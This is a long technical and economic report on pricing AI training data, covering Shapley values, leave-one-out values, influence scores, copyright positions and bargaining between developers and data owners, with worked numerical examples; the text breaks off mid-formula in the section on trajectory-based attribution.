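# Fair Valuation of AI Training Data: Attribution Limits and Unequal Bargaining

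## What is being valued, and what a fair price could mean

Training data is the text, images, audio and video that a company uses to build a generative AI model. Much of it has owners, and publishers, record labels and individual artists have asked AI companies to pay for it. Some companies have signed licences while denying that they owe anything. Basing payment on the value of a body of work requires knowing how much that work contributes to a model. This is hard to measure, and a measurement would not by itself determine the price.

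Three roles recur in this report. The *developer* trains the model. The *seller* holds the right to license a dataset, and may be a publisher, a record label, a platform or one person. The *creator* made the work and often is not the seller. When a forum licenses its users' posts, for example, the forum is the seller and its millions of users are the creators.

### How a model uses data, and what a licence allows

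A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how training sets them. The weights start out random. The developer feeds in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely, and moves on to the next passage. Models of images and sound learn in broadly the same way. One language model that Google researchers described in 2022 was trained on more than two billion documents, including four million books.

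Developers gather training data by scraping websites, downloading ready-made collections, keeping what their own users type, and buying licences. When they call data "publicly available", they may mean only that a copy was on the internet. The Copyright Office gives the example of the Pile, a widely used text collection that included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers then filter the raw material, strip out menus and error messages, and often sample some sources, such as Wikipedia, more heavily than others. So a work's effect on the finished model depends partly on choices its owner never sees.

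A licence may cover training, retrieval, or both. In retrieval, the system looks up a document when a user asks a question and gives both to the model. The developer can log each lookup and pay for it. Most of the difficulty in valuing data comes from training, because every passage changes the same weights, which leaves nothing as easy to count as a lookup.

### Attribution, valuation and price

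People who argue about fair pay often conflate attribution, valuation and price. *Attribution* traces a model's behaviour or output to the training data responsible for it. *Valuation* estimates how much a dataset adds to the model as a whole. *Price* is the amount actually paid.

Suppose a music generator produces a tune close to a certain recording, and attribution methods trace the tune to that recording with confidence. If the training set holds fifty others much like it, the developer could drop that recording and lose almost nothing, so its value is low. A large collection of dull, correct prose could be valuable because it improves every answer a little, even though no single answer can be traced to it.

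Price can change without either of the others changing. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, point out that some licences came out of litigation, in which case the developer is paying partly to end a lawsuit. They also separate the problem of how to price a whole bundle of data from the problem of how to divide the proceeds among its contributors. A perfect measure of each contributor's share would solve only the second problem.

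*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes basing the form of each music creator's contract on how accurately the platform can trace generated songs to that creator's catalogue. The platform would still have to decide how much a traced song is worth.

### Measuring what a dataset adds

Valuation begins with a *utility function*, v(S), which scores how good a model is when trained on the set of data S. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (Naggita and LaChance, 2025) uses the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. The *marginal contribution* of a dataset i to S is the change in score from adding i, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The *leave-one-out value* of i is its marginal contribution to the rest of the full training set N. It equals v(N) − v(N without i), the utility lost when the developer removes i and retrains.

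An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A developer owns a large corpus and is considering adding the archives of two newspapers, A and B, which covered the same region over the same years. The score is the percentage of test questions the developer's model answers correctly.

| Archives added to the developer's own corpus | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A only | 70 |
| B only | 70 |
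| A and B | 71 |

If archives A and B each add ten points alone but eleven together, each has a leave-one-out value of one, because removing it loses only one point. These values sum to two, although the archives together add eleven. With complementary data, leave-one-out values overstate the total instead. If a translation model needs both an English text and its French version, and the pair adds eleven points while neither text adds anything alone, each has a leave-one-out value of eleven, and the two values sum to twice the pair's contribution. The Shapley value, which averages a dataset's marginal contribution over every order in which the datasets could be added, would give each dataset 5.5 points in both examples.

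Computing any of these numbers requires choosing v, and that choice affects which data gets a high value. A legal archive may have no value if v measures performance on a medical test. In a dataset of climate simulations where 91.3 percent of runs succeeded, Naggita and LaChance found that two Shapley-based methods gave the rare failures lower values than the common successes, although a user of a model trained on this data may care most about the failures. A variant designed to treat the classes separately narrowed the gap.

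*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) notes that machine learning research reports contribution in technical units and does not convert them into prices. An extra point of accuracy has no fixed monetary value. It might lift a product past its rival, or customers might not notice it.

### Why data is an unusual good

Economists call data *nonrival* because, unlike grain, it is not used up, so any number of developers can train on the same archive. Serving one more buyer costs the seller very little, so production cost is almost no guide to the price of a further licence. A developer may still pay extra for exclusivity, since an archive that every competitor holds gives no advantage. Use can also do harm less directly. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list ageing, deliberate poisoning and the leakage of test questions into training sets among the ways data loses its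 usefulness.

The worth of a dataset also depends on what the buyer already holds. In the newspaper example, a developer without B would gain ten points from A and a developer with B would gain one, and neither figure is the "true" value of A. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, model performance improves with the quantity of data as a power law, with exponents typically between 0.3 and 0.5, so each further batch of similar material adds less than the last. They caution that nobody knows whether this holds beyond the stock of public internet text, or for specialised, high-quality data.

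A buyer cannot judge a dataset without inspecting it, but a buyer who has inspected all of it may have a perfect copy, which leaves the seller with little to sell. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. Samples help, but they cannot establish with certainty what the rest of the data is like or how the whole dataset would combine with a corpus that the developer keeps secret. Even full inspection does not show whether everyone with rights in the data consented, so the legal position remains unclear.

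### Four tests of fairness

"Fair" could mean many things, but four requirements cover most of what owners and developers argue about. Later sections apply them to particular methods and contracts.

1. **Contribution.** Pay should track what the data adds to the model. *AME* (2026), a proposal for dividing revenue among contributors to generative AI, observes that payment by volume is easy to run and misses real differences in value.
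2. **Stability.** The same data should get roughly the same score when the developer repeats the measurement or changes some incidental detail.
3. **Resistance to gaming.** A seller should not gain by padding or copying its data, and a developer should not gain by tuning the measurement downwards.
4. **Fair bargaining.** The terms should not merely reflect one side's ignorance or its lack of alternatives. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes ignorance on both sides: with opaque valuation, sellers cannot support the prices they ask, and buyers cannot check whether premium data improves their models.

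Stability is harder to achieve than it looks. Naggita and LaChance took nine small tabular datasets, deleted some entries, and filled the gaps using twelve routine methods, keeping everything else fixed. The ranking of data points by value differed significantly between any two methods. In one comparison the rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some points changed value sharply even though only their neighbours had been altered. The experiments used simple classifiers, so the figures do not carry over to language models. The concern about who controls the valuation still applies, because the party that pays for the data usually also prepares it.

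The tests can conflict. In the example of the two newspapers, if the developer pays $1 million per point, the Shapley value gives each paper $5.5 million, which divides the full eleven points and treats equal archives equally. But suppose A submits a second copy of its archive under another name. The copy adds nothing to the model, but the formula treats it as a third seller's archive, so A's two identities collect a total of $7 million while B's payment falls to $4 million. Leave-one-out payments remove this incentive because removing either copy of A's archive would not reduce the model's performance, so A would lose its own fee by cheating. But if both papers are honest, each receives only $1 million, and the developer keeps the benefit of the other nine points.

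Hard bargaining could also end near that low figure, because the developer can truthfully tell each paper that it hardly needs a second once the other has signed. If A and B sold jointly, they could ask for up to $11 million. Neither the fourth test by itself nor a measurement of contribution can settle whether the joint sale corrects a weak bargaining position or creates a cartel.

### Whether developers owe anything

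All of this assumes that some payment is due, which many developers and quite a few scholars deny. In the United States, they rely mainly on *fair use*, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work, and they tend to favor "transformative" uses, which have a further purpose or different character. Meta told the Copyright Office that training serves to "identify language patterns across a broad body of content", without extracting the expression that copyright protects. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the consolidated litigation against OpenAI, Sag (2026) argues that training is highly transformative, that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that licensing at internet scale is impossible.

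Some authors also take this side. Writing for the Authors Alliance, Kang (2026) says in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that writers build on existing works and need fair use to keep protecting learning, research and creative reuse. On this view, a rule made to restrain AI would also restrict writers.

The practical objection to paying individual owners is transaction costs. Much of the web consists of reviews, comments and casual posts whose owners nobody could find, let alone negotiate with. The investment firm a16z told the Copyright Office that paying individual owners more than a negligible amount would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, feared a "worst of both worlds" in which fees exclude all but the largest developers and still bring creators almost nothing.

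Owners answer that developers who need the material should budget for it as they do for computing power. The Authors Guild asked the Copyright Office why authors' contribution should be "free for the taking" when generative AI is nothing without their works. Publishers argue that unlicensed training forces authors to subsidise products that compete with them. The Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief in the OpenAI litigation, denies that training is transformative and says that robust licensing markets already exist. Jia and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on copyright. If the people who generate data get no return, they argue, good and varied data will become scarcer, which will hurt developers too.

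The Copyright Office sided with copyright owners on whether AI training is comparable to human learning. It reasoned that a student may not copy every book in a library for the sake of education, and that a human reader keeps only imperfect impressions, whereas training makes perfect copies. But it did not conclude that all training requires a licence. It distinguished sharply between a model built to moderate content and one built to generate characters from a popular animated series, and it saw many uses as falling between the two.

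As of early November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI training violates copyright, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) takes the view that it does not, but leaves the question to the courts. It still asks Congress to consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively without antitrust liability.

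Part of this dispute is about measurement. Meta also told the Copyright Office that any fair royalty would be "incredibly small", given how little one work matters in a training set. This leave-one-out argument is probably right for a single book among four million, but the Authors Guild is talking about all the books together. As with the two newspapers, each book can be nearly dispensable while the group is not, so both sides may be right about the facts and still disagree by billions of dollars.

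## The Shapley value of a dataset: definition, cost and stability

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his average over every order of arrival in 1953, as a way to divide the proceeds of any joint venture. For dataset i among n datasets, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other datasets, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of datasets in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the datasets in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the marginal contribution of i to S.

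Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N), the utility of the full set, if v is zero when there is no data.
- Symmetry: two datasets that add the same amount to every set of the others have equal values.
- Null player: a dataset that adds nothing to any set has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if the utility is the sum of two scores, a dataset's value is the sum of its values under each score.

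The first three are recognisable as ideas about fairness. Additivity is mostly a convenience that lets someone value data one test question at a time and add up the results.

Suppose archives A and B are near-copies and C is different. Utility is the number of points by which they raise the developer's score. A alone, B alone, or A and B together add 6 points. C alone adds 3. C with either or both of the others adds 10. The six possible orders give these marginal contributions:

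| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **3.17** | **3.17** | **3.67** |

The leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 4, so six of the ten points are not assigned to anyone. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to base royalties on the Shapley value. Near-copies are common in practice. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) reports that 3 to 14 percent of the tokens in web collections such as Common Crawl belong to text that appears almost identically in several documents.

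The owner of C may still feel unfairly treated, because C earns only half a point more than either near-copy even though it is the only archive the developer cannot replace.

### The cost, and four ways round it

Computing exact Shapley values for three archives requires training seven models, one for each combination of archives. For n sources, the number of models is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 511 for nine sources, about a million for twenty and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Nobody can train that many language models, so every practical method estimates the values.

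**Permutation sampling** uses a random sample of the orders. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Data Shapley, the method Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou used to bring the Shapley value into machine learning in 2019. The program draws a random order, adds the data one item at a time, retrains after each addition and records the gain. It repeats this with new orders and averages each item's gains. Items that arrive late usually add very little, so the program stops going through an order once the gains become negligible and records zeros for the remaining items. Each order still takes up to n trainings. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* used 64 orders, which was feasible only because its model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

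The second way to reduce the computation is to use a **proxy model**. The developer values the data on a small model and assumes that a large one would rank the sources in the same order. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* also does this, then multiplies the results by the ratio of the two model sizes raised to the power 0.28 to translate them to the large model's scale. Because the multiplier is the same for every source, it leaves everyone's share unchanged and cannot correct the ranking if the large model would have ordered the sources differently. The paper says there is no guarantee that rankings carry over.

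Sun and colleagues train a second network, called an explainer, to predict the training data's Shapley values for any new prediction. A platform could then divide the payment for each prediction without further retraining. They tested the explainer on image datasets.

**Valuing data within one training run** avoids retraining altogether. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, make use of the fact that training proceeds in many small steps. The method works as follows:

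1. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient shows how the error on that example responds to a small change in each weight.
2. The program also computes the gradient for a validation text, which represents what the developer wants the model to do well.
3. If the two gradients point the same way, learning from the example also reduces the error on the validation text. The example's Shapley value for that step is approximately the step size multiplied by the dot product of the two gradients, a number that measures their agreement.
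4. By additivity, the example's value for the whole run is the sum over all the steps.

A finer version adds a correction for interactions within a batch, so near-copies that turn up together share the credit.

Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million weights, using a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. The simple version added almost nothing to the training time, and the finer one roughly doubled it. About 16 percent of the text had negative values. When they retrained the model without that text, it reached the same test error in about 25 percent fewer steps, which is good evidence that the values reflect how the text affects training.

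However, the developer has to choose the validation text before training starts. The method also measures only an archive's effect during this run, because each step begins from weights that all the other data has already shaped. It does not estimate how the model would have turned out without the archive, which an owner might want to know.

**Language-model arithmetic** applies when a developer adjusts an already trained language model with preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) train the base model once on each source alone. A source's effect on an answer is the log-probability that its model gives the answer minus the log-probability that the base model gives it. To score the answer as a model trained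 on several sources would, they add those sources' effects to the base model's log-probability.

This is exact, up to a constant that does not affect comparisons between answers, if the developer trains on the sources one after another and each stage reaches its optimum. Real training falls short of the optimum, so Tamine and colleagues checked combinations of three, six and nine sources on small models from the SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 families. The error was never more than twice the difference between two runs with different random seeds. With nine sources, the method needed nine training runs instead of 511. But the derivation depends on the formula for preference training, so it does not cover the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from books and articles.

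| Method | Trainings needed | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Up to n for each sampled order | Logistic regression |
| Proxy model | The same, but on a cheap model | Logistic regression, with no check against a large model |
| Single training run | One | GPT-2 small (about 124 million weights) |
| Language-model arithmetic | n | Small models from four families |

The models that developers sell are far larger than any of these.

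### What happens when there are many sources

With a great many sources, most Shapley values must be small however well anyone estimates them. Efficiency fixes the total, so the average value among a million sources is a millionth of it. In July 2026, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out what happens to one particular source as others join. They hold source i fixed and draw the others at random from a common population. As the number of sources I grows, the value of source i approaches:

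(nᵢcᵢ / n̄) × (H_{I−1} / I)

Here nᵢ is the number of items in source i, and n̄ is the average number per source. The term cᵢ measures how the source's content differs from the average mix in ways that affect the utility. It is positive if shifting the mix towards source i would improve the model, negative if that would make it worse, and zero if the source does not differ in these ways. H_{I−1} is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1), which grows about as fast as log I.

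The formula follows from how much source i changes the pool it joins. If the pool already holds k typical sources, source i makes up about nᵢ/(k n̄) of it, so it adds about that fraction of cᵢ. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every k from 0 to I − 1. Averaging the 1/k terms gives the harmonic number divided by I, so the value shrinks like log I / I.

For a source of average size with cᵢ equal to one point, the formula gives 5.18/100, or 0.0518 points, among 100 sources and 14.39/1,000,000, or 0.0000144 points, among 1,000,000 sources. At $1 million per point, as in the newspaper example, the source's value falls from about $51,800 to about $14.

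With the logarithm, distinctive sources that improve the mix are worth more than an equal split would give them, and those that worsen it are worth less, possibly a negative amount. These gains and losses cancel out across the population because cᵢ measures departure from the average mix, so the products nᵢcᵢ average to zero.

The formula assumes that utility depends on the mix of data and not on its amount, so a thousand documents are as good as a billion in the same proportions. But language models improve with more data even when the mix stays the same. The formula gives no credit to a source that mostly adds bulk. It probably fits best when a developer already has so much text that more of the same hardly helps.

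The approximation's relative error also falls slowly, only as 1/log I. Tamine and colleagues tested the approximation on synthetic data with up to 3,500 sources and a made-up utility function, without training any models.

With a million sources, an estimate accurate to a thousandth of a point would have an error about 70 times the value in the example. To guarantee a small relative error from permutation sampling, Tamine and colleagues require many more than I²/(log I)² random orders, where I is the number of sources. That threshold is about 470 for 100 sources and about 5 billion for a million. This is a worst-case bound, and the errors in their simulation fell faster.

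Meta's claim that any royalty for a single work would be tiny therefore holds under Shapley values as well as leave-one-out, although the Shapley values of all the books add up to what the books contribute together.

### How stable the values are

Most Shapley calculations require scoring models trained on datasets so small that no developer would use them, such as a language model trained on a single cookbook.

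In the example of the three archives, suppose the developer decides that one archive is too little to train on and gives A, B and C a score of zero when alone, keeping every other score the same. The Shapley values change from 3.17, 3.17 and 3.67 to 2.67, 2.67 and 4.67. C gains a point although the model trained on all three archives is as good as before. The leave-one-out values stay at 0, 0 and 4, because they depend only on the scores of the full set and of the sets with one archive missing.

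Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, measured this effect on five real datasets, treating each record as a separate contributor. They varied the size below which a set of records is treated as empty, up to a tenth of the dataset. In a credit dataset, moving from the least to the most favourable cutoff could raise a record's payout by about five times the average payout for a typical record, and by about fifteen times for some.

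Changing the score from squared error to its square root also changed the payouts, even though both scores rank all models in the same order and so should lead to the same choice of model. Small changes in the relative weight given to false alarms and missed cases changed the payouts too, and all of these choices are defensible.

The values of larger sources may be more stable than those of single records. In the work on language-model arithmetic, Tamine and colleagues valued their nine sources with three different reward models, which are programs that grade answers, and got broadly consistent results. But grouping records does not guarantee stability. Diehl and Wilson found that, even with random groups containing a tenth of the records, the choice of utility function could still favour one group over another. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono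 and Heymann, 2025) provides a way to calculate how far a dataset's values will shift as the utility changes, so a contract could at least require the developer to report that shift.

Randomness in training also makes Shapley values unstable. Two runs on the same data start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, so they produce slightly different models. The contribution of one document in a large corpus can easily be smaller than that difference. In the royalty proposal, Wang and colleagues argue that randomness has little effect when each owner holds a whole collection, but expect the shares of owners with very little data to be noisy.

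The choice of training algorithm can also affect the values. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computed values for the same data and model design under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and under Adam. Adam, which most developers of modern models use, adjusts the step for each weight using a record of past gradients. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.06, though noise may be part of the reason, since these were values for single examples.

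This is a problem for the single-run method, whose formula assumes SGD. Ding and colleagues tested it with texts that repeated part of a training passage word for word. On average, the SGD formula ranked that passage 166th, and a version they derived for Adam ranked it between third and fourth. The Adam version slows training by only about 5 percent.

### Banzhaf and Beta values

Two other members of the semivalue family give different weights to the same marginal contributions in order to cope with noise.

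The **Banzhaf value** gives every set equal weight. In a large collection, most sets contain about half of the sources, so the Banzhaf value mainly measures what a dataset adds to about half the collection. Very small sets have almost no effect. With 100 sources, the empty set has a weight of 1/100 in the Shapley value and 1/2⁹⁹ in the Banzhaf value.

Beta Shapley puts more weight on small sets because a dataset makes a bigger difference when there is little else to learn from, so its effect is easier to distinguish from noise.

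Neither satisfies efficiency. The Banzhaf values of the three archives are 3.25, 3.25 and 3.75, which add up to 10.25, although there are only 10 points to share. Scaling them down to total 10 gives 3.17, 3.17 and 3.66, almost the same as the Shapley values, but the scaled Banzhaf and Shapley values can differ much more when there are more sources.

Diehl and Wilson found that changing the treatment of small sets affected Banzhaf rankings much less than Shapley rankings. Both rankings were about equally unstable under the other two changes, so the Banzhaf value addresses only part of the problem. Beta Shapley relies more heavily on small sets, so it should be more sensitive to how they are treated.

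### Choosing data by its value

A developer with a limited budget might want to license the archives with the highest Shapley values. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this method can be no better than choosing at random if the developer knows nothing else about the utility function.

They give an example with three sources and a test that covers three subjects equally. In one scenario, each source covers a different subject, so any two sources together score 2/3. In another, sources 1 and 2 cover the same two subjects and source 3 covers the remaining one. Sources 1 and 2 together still score 2/3, but either one scores 1 when combined with source 3. Every source has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios, so a developer that can afford two sources and sees only these values cannot tell whether the choice of pair matters or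 which pair to buy.

Reducing 2ⁿ − 1 scores to n Shapley values necessarily loses information. The proof also applies to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

Selecting data by Shapley value works in some cases. If a dataset mixes good and bad examples, and swapping a bad one for a good one never makes the model worse, then the good ones have the highest values. This would explain why the method is often useful for finding mislabelled data.

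Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, reply that the proof allows for any utility function, whereas those that arise in machine learning have more structure. Their method, NASH, computes separate Shapley values for each validation example. For any one example, a piece of training data tends to be consistently helpful or consistently harmful. NASH then builds a selection piece by piece, giving less and less credit for help with validation examples that the selection already handles well, so it is less likely to choose redundant data. Tian and colleagues report that NASH substantially improves selection across various datasets and models.

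I think this reply succeeds for selection, but it doesn't help much with payment.

 NASH works by keeping many values for each dataset, and a royalty has to come down to a single number.

### The royalty-share proposal

A song or a paragraph has no accuracy score, so paying for generated content by Shapley value requires a different utility function. The 2024 royalty proposal by Wang and colleagues supplied one, and with it the first full scheme for dividing generative AI revenue by Shapley value. (A 2023 proposal for music, by Junwei Deng and Jiaqi Ma, used an approximation to leave-one-out values.) It starts from an output x that a user has paid for, and scores each set of sources S by how likely a model trained on S would have been to produce x:

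v(S) = log [ p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ]

Here p_S(x) is the probability of x under the model trained on S, and p_∅(x) is its probability under a baseline model trained only on public-domain material. An owner's *Shapley Royalty Share* is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the owners' values, after setting any negative values to zero. If a user pays a dollar and the developer passes all of it on to the owners, an owner with a share of 0.3 gets 30 cents. To save computation, the developer could calculate the shares for a sample of outputs and apply the average shares to its total revenue.

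Wang and colleagues tested this on image models, using paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The artist whose style an image most resembled had the largest share. They also tested it on Pythia 410M, a language model with 410 million weights, treating each of five text collections as an owner. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

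The results for unrelated outputs are less reassuring. When the model drew a Coca-Cola logo, which none of the four brands in the test owned, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues see this as a good sign because the formula favours no brand. But the formula also pays out the whole royalty, however little the owners contributed. For a page of algebra exercises, every collection except Wikipedia had a very low or negative value, so Wikipedia would receive nearly all of the royalty.

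The proposal is suited to a few large data owners. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could raise its share by submitting copies, and that log-probability is only a stand-in for revenue. They also note that the efficiency axiom loses its meaning once the formula turns values into ratios.

### Who counts as a contributor

Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(N). If the only players are datasets, the Shapley value therefore assigns them all the value the data makes possible, leaving nothing for the developer's computing power and engineering, without which there would be no model. The developer does keep the value of whatever its model could do without the licensed data, since v counts only the improvement.

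Wang and colleagues suggest including the developer as a player. Any set without the developer then has a utility of zero, because nobody trains the model. In the example of the three archives, this gives the developer 5.92 of the 10 points. They would use that figure to decide how much to set aside for data, and divide the rest among the owners by royalty share. But one could equally well pay each archive its own Shapley value in the larger game, and the results differ:

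| Players and method | A | B | C | Developer's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives only | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 | 0 |
| Developer takes 5.92, archives split the rest by royalty share | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.50 | 5.92 |
| Developer and archives in one game | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.92 | 5.92 |
| Developer and a separate computing supplier, both essential | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.30 | 7.60 |

In the last row, the archives' total falls from 4.08 to 2.40 points only because two companies now do what one did before. If a rival developer could do the same job, the first developer would no longer be essential and its share would fall. The players must be chosen before the axioms can be applied, so the axioms cannot settle how much should go to data.

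The Shapley value depends on the choice of utility function. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) considers several rules for paying publishers whose articles an AI system uses to answer questions. One splits the money equally among the publishers, and another pays whichever publisher broke the news. The paper proves that both are Shapley values, each for a different utility function. Two publishers could therefore demand quite different payments and both correctly call theirs the Shapley value.

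### What has followed

Later work has mostly kept the royalty share and tried to repair or extend it. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proposes a version that stops owners from gaining by splitting their data among shell companies. *AME* includes different types of contributor at different stages of producing an image. It scores a set of contributions by how similar the images generated from it are to the target image, with a penalty for small sets.

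Shapley values are also used commercially, though not to value training data. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Parallel, a start-up building a search engine for AI agents, recently launched a programme called Index that pays publishers and independent creators when agents use their work. Index sets the payments by estimating each source's Shapley value. Testing what an answer would look like without a given article takes much less computation than retraining a model without it.

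## Influence scores: how they are computed and how far they can be trusted

An influence score estimates how much one training example changed a model's behaviour on one query, without retraining the model. The query can be any text, including an answer the model has just given a customer, so the method suits owners who want payment each time a model draws on their work. It needs only one trained model, whereas most Shapley calculations need many, but it relies on a series of approximations.

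### From removal to a formula

The score approximates a leave-one-out effect, measured as the change in the model's error on the query. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the idea from statistics to deep learning in 2017, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation. L(z) is the loss on an example z, which is low when the model gives the actual text a high probability. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss over n examples.

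1. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε × L(z). Setting ε to −1/n removes z altogether.
2. At the new minimum, the gradient of this total is zero.
3. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0. So the weights move at the rate dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).
4. The loss on the query z′ changes as the weights move, at the rate −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).
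5. Multiplying by −1/n gives the effect of removal. The loss on the query rises by about 1/n times ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Dropping the constant 1/n leaves the influence score:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which describes how hard that example pushes on each weight. H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. Where the training data tightly constrains the weights, the curvature is high and H⁻¹ shrinks the push. Where the loss is nearly flat, the same push moves the weights much further. ∇L(z′)ᵀ converts this movement into a change in the loss on the query. A positive score means that the example made the model more likely to produce the query text, and a negative score means that it made the model less likely to do so.

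Suppose a model has a single weight, which it always predicts, and its loss is half the squared error. A developer trains it on 100 numbers that average 5, so the weight becomes 5. One of the numbers is 9, with a gradient of 5 − 9 = −4. For a query of 4, the gradient is 5 − 4 = 1. The curvature is 1, so the influence score is −4, and the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the loss on the query by −4/100, or −0.04. Retraining without the 9 changes the loss by −0.0396.

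If the training set is only 2, 4 and 9, the average is still 5 and the score is still −4, but the formula predicts that removing 9 will change the loss by −1.33, a larger drop than the entire loss of 0.5. The loss actually stays the same, because the weight moves from 5 to 3, which is just as far from 4. The formula extends a straight line from an infinitesimal change, so it is safer for one page among billions than for an archive that makes up a tenth of the corpus.

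### Where large networks break the assumptions

The second step of the derivation requires training to have reached a true minimum, and developers rarely train a large network that far. The third step requires H to have an inverse and the loss to curve upwards in every direction. Large networks have flat directions, in which the weights can move without changing the loss, and others in which the loss curves downwards. A flat direction makes H singular, so inverting it is like dividing by zero.

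The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the standard remedies shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect people assume it measures.

Influence scores estimate a leave-one-out effect, which is as sensitive to the random seed as Shapley values are, so even an exact score could fail the stability test. An exact score would also give very little to each of two near-copies, as leave-one-out payments did for the two newspapers.

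### Four kinds of shortcut

H has an entry for every pair of weights. For the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model with about 125 million weights, that is about 16 quadrillion entries. The gradients are large too. Storing them for just 10,000 examples on a model with 7 billion weights would take roughly 140 terabytes, according to *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Every practical method therefore takes shortcuts.

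The simplest method is **gradient similarity**, which leaves out H and uses the dot product of the two gradients, or the cosine of the angle between them, as the score. The single-run Shapley method makes the same comparison at every training step, whereas gradient similarity usually makes it once, on the finished model. A variant called TracIn adds up the results from several saved checkpoints. These methods take little compute, but they ignore how strongly the training data already constrains the weights.

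**TRAK and LoGra** compress the gradients. Multiplying a gradient by a suitable random matrix shrinks it to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving its dot products with other gradients. TRAK applies one such matrix to the whole gradient. A layer's gradient comes from two smaller arrays, the inputs to the layer and the gradients at its outputs. LoGra compresses each array separately and never builds the full gradient. Both methods also estimate the curvature, which is much easier at this reduced size. The developer can store the compressed gradients once and reuse them for every query.

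**EK-FAC and TrackStar** use more elaborate estimates of the curvature. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the curvature matrix H with two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this reduces 5.6 trillion entries to about 10 million. The replacement has no negative curvature, so adding a little damping guarantees that it can be inverted. Fitting it takes one pass over the training data, plus a second for a correction that the simpler K-FAC omits. The original version of EK-FAC also needs full-sized gradients for scoring.

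TrackStar instead estimates the curvature from compressed gradients in a single pass. It gives less weight to the gradient directions that dominate the queries in general, then scales every gradient to the same length so that a few very large ones do not outweigh the rest.

**Unrolling** the training run does away with the assumption of a minimum. Suppose the example z appeared at step s of a run with T steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), give the effect of removing it from that step as approximately:

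ηₛ ∇L(z′)ᵀ [ (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) ] ∇L(z)

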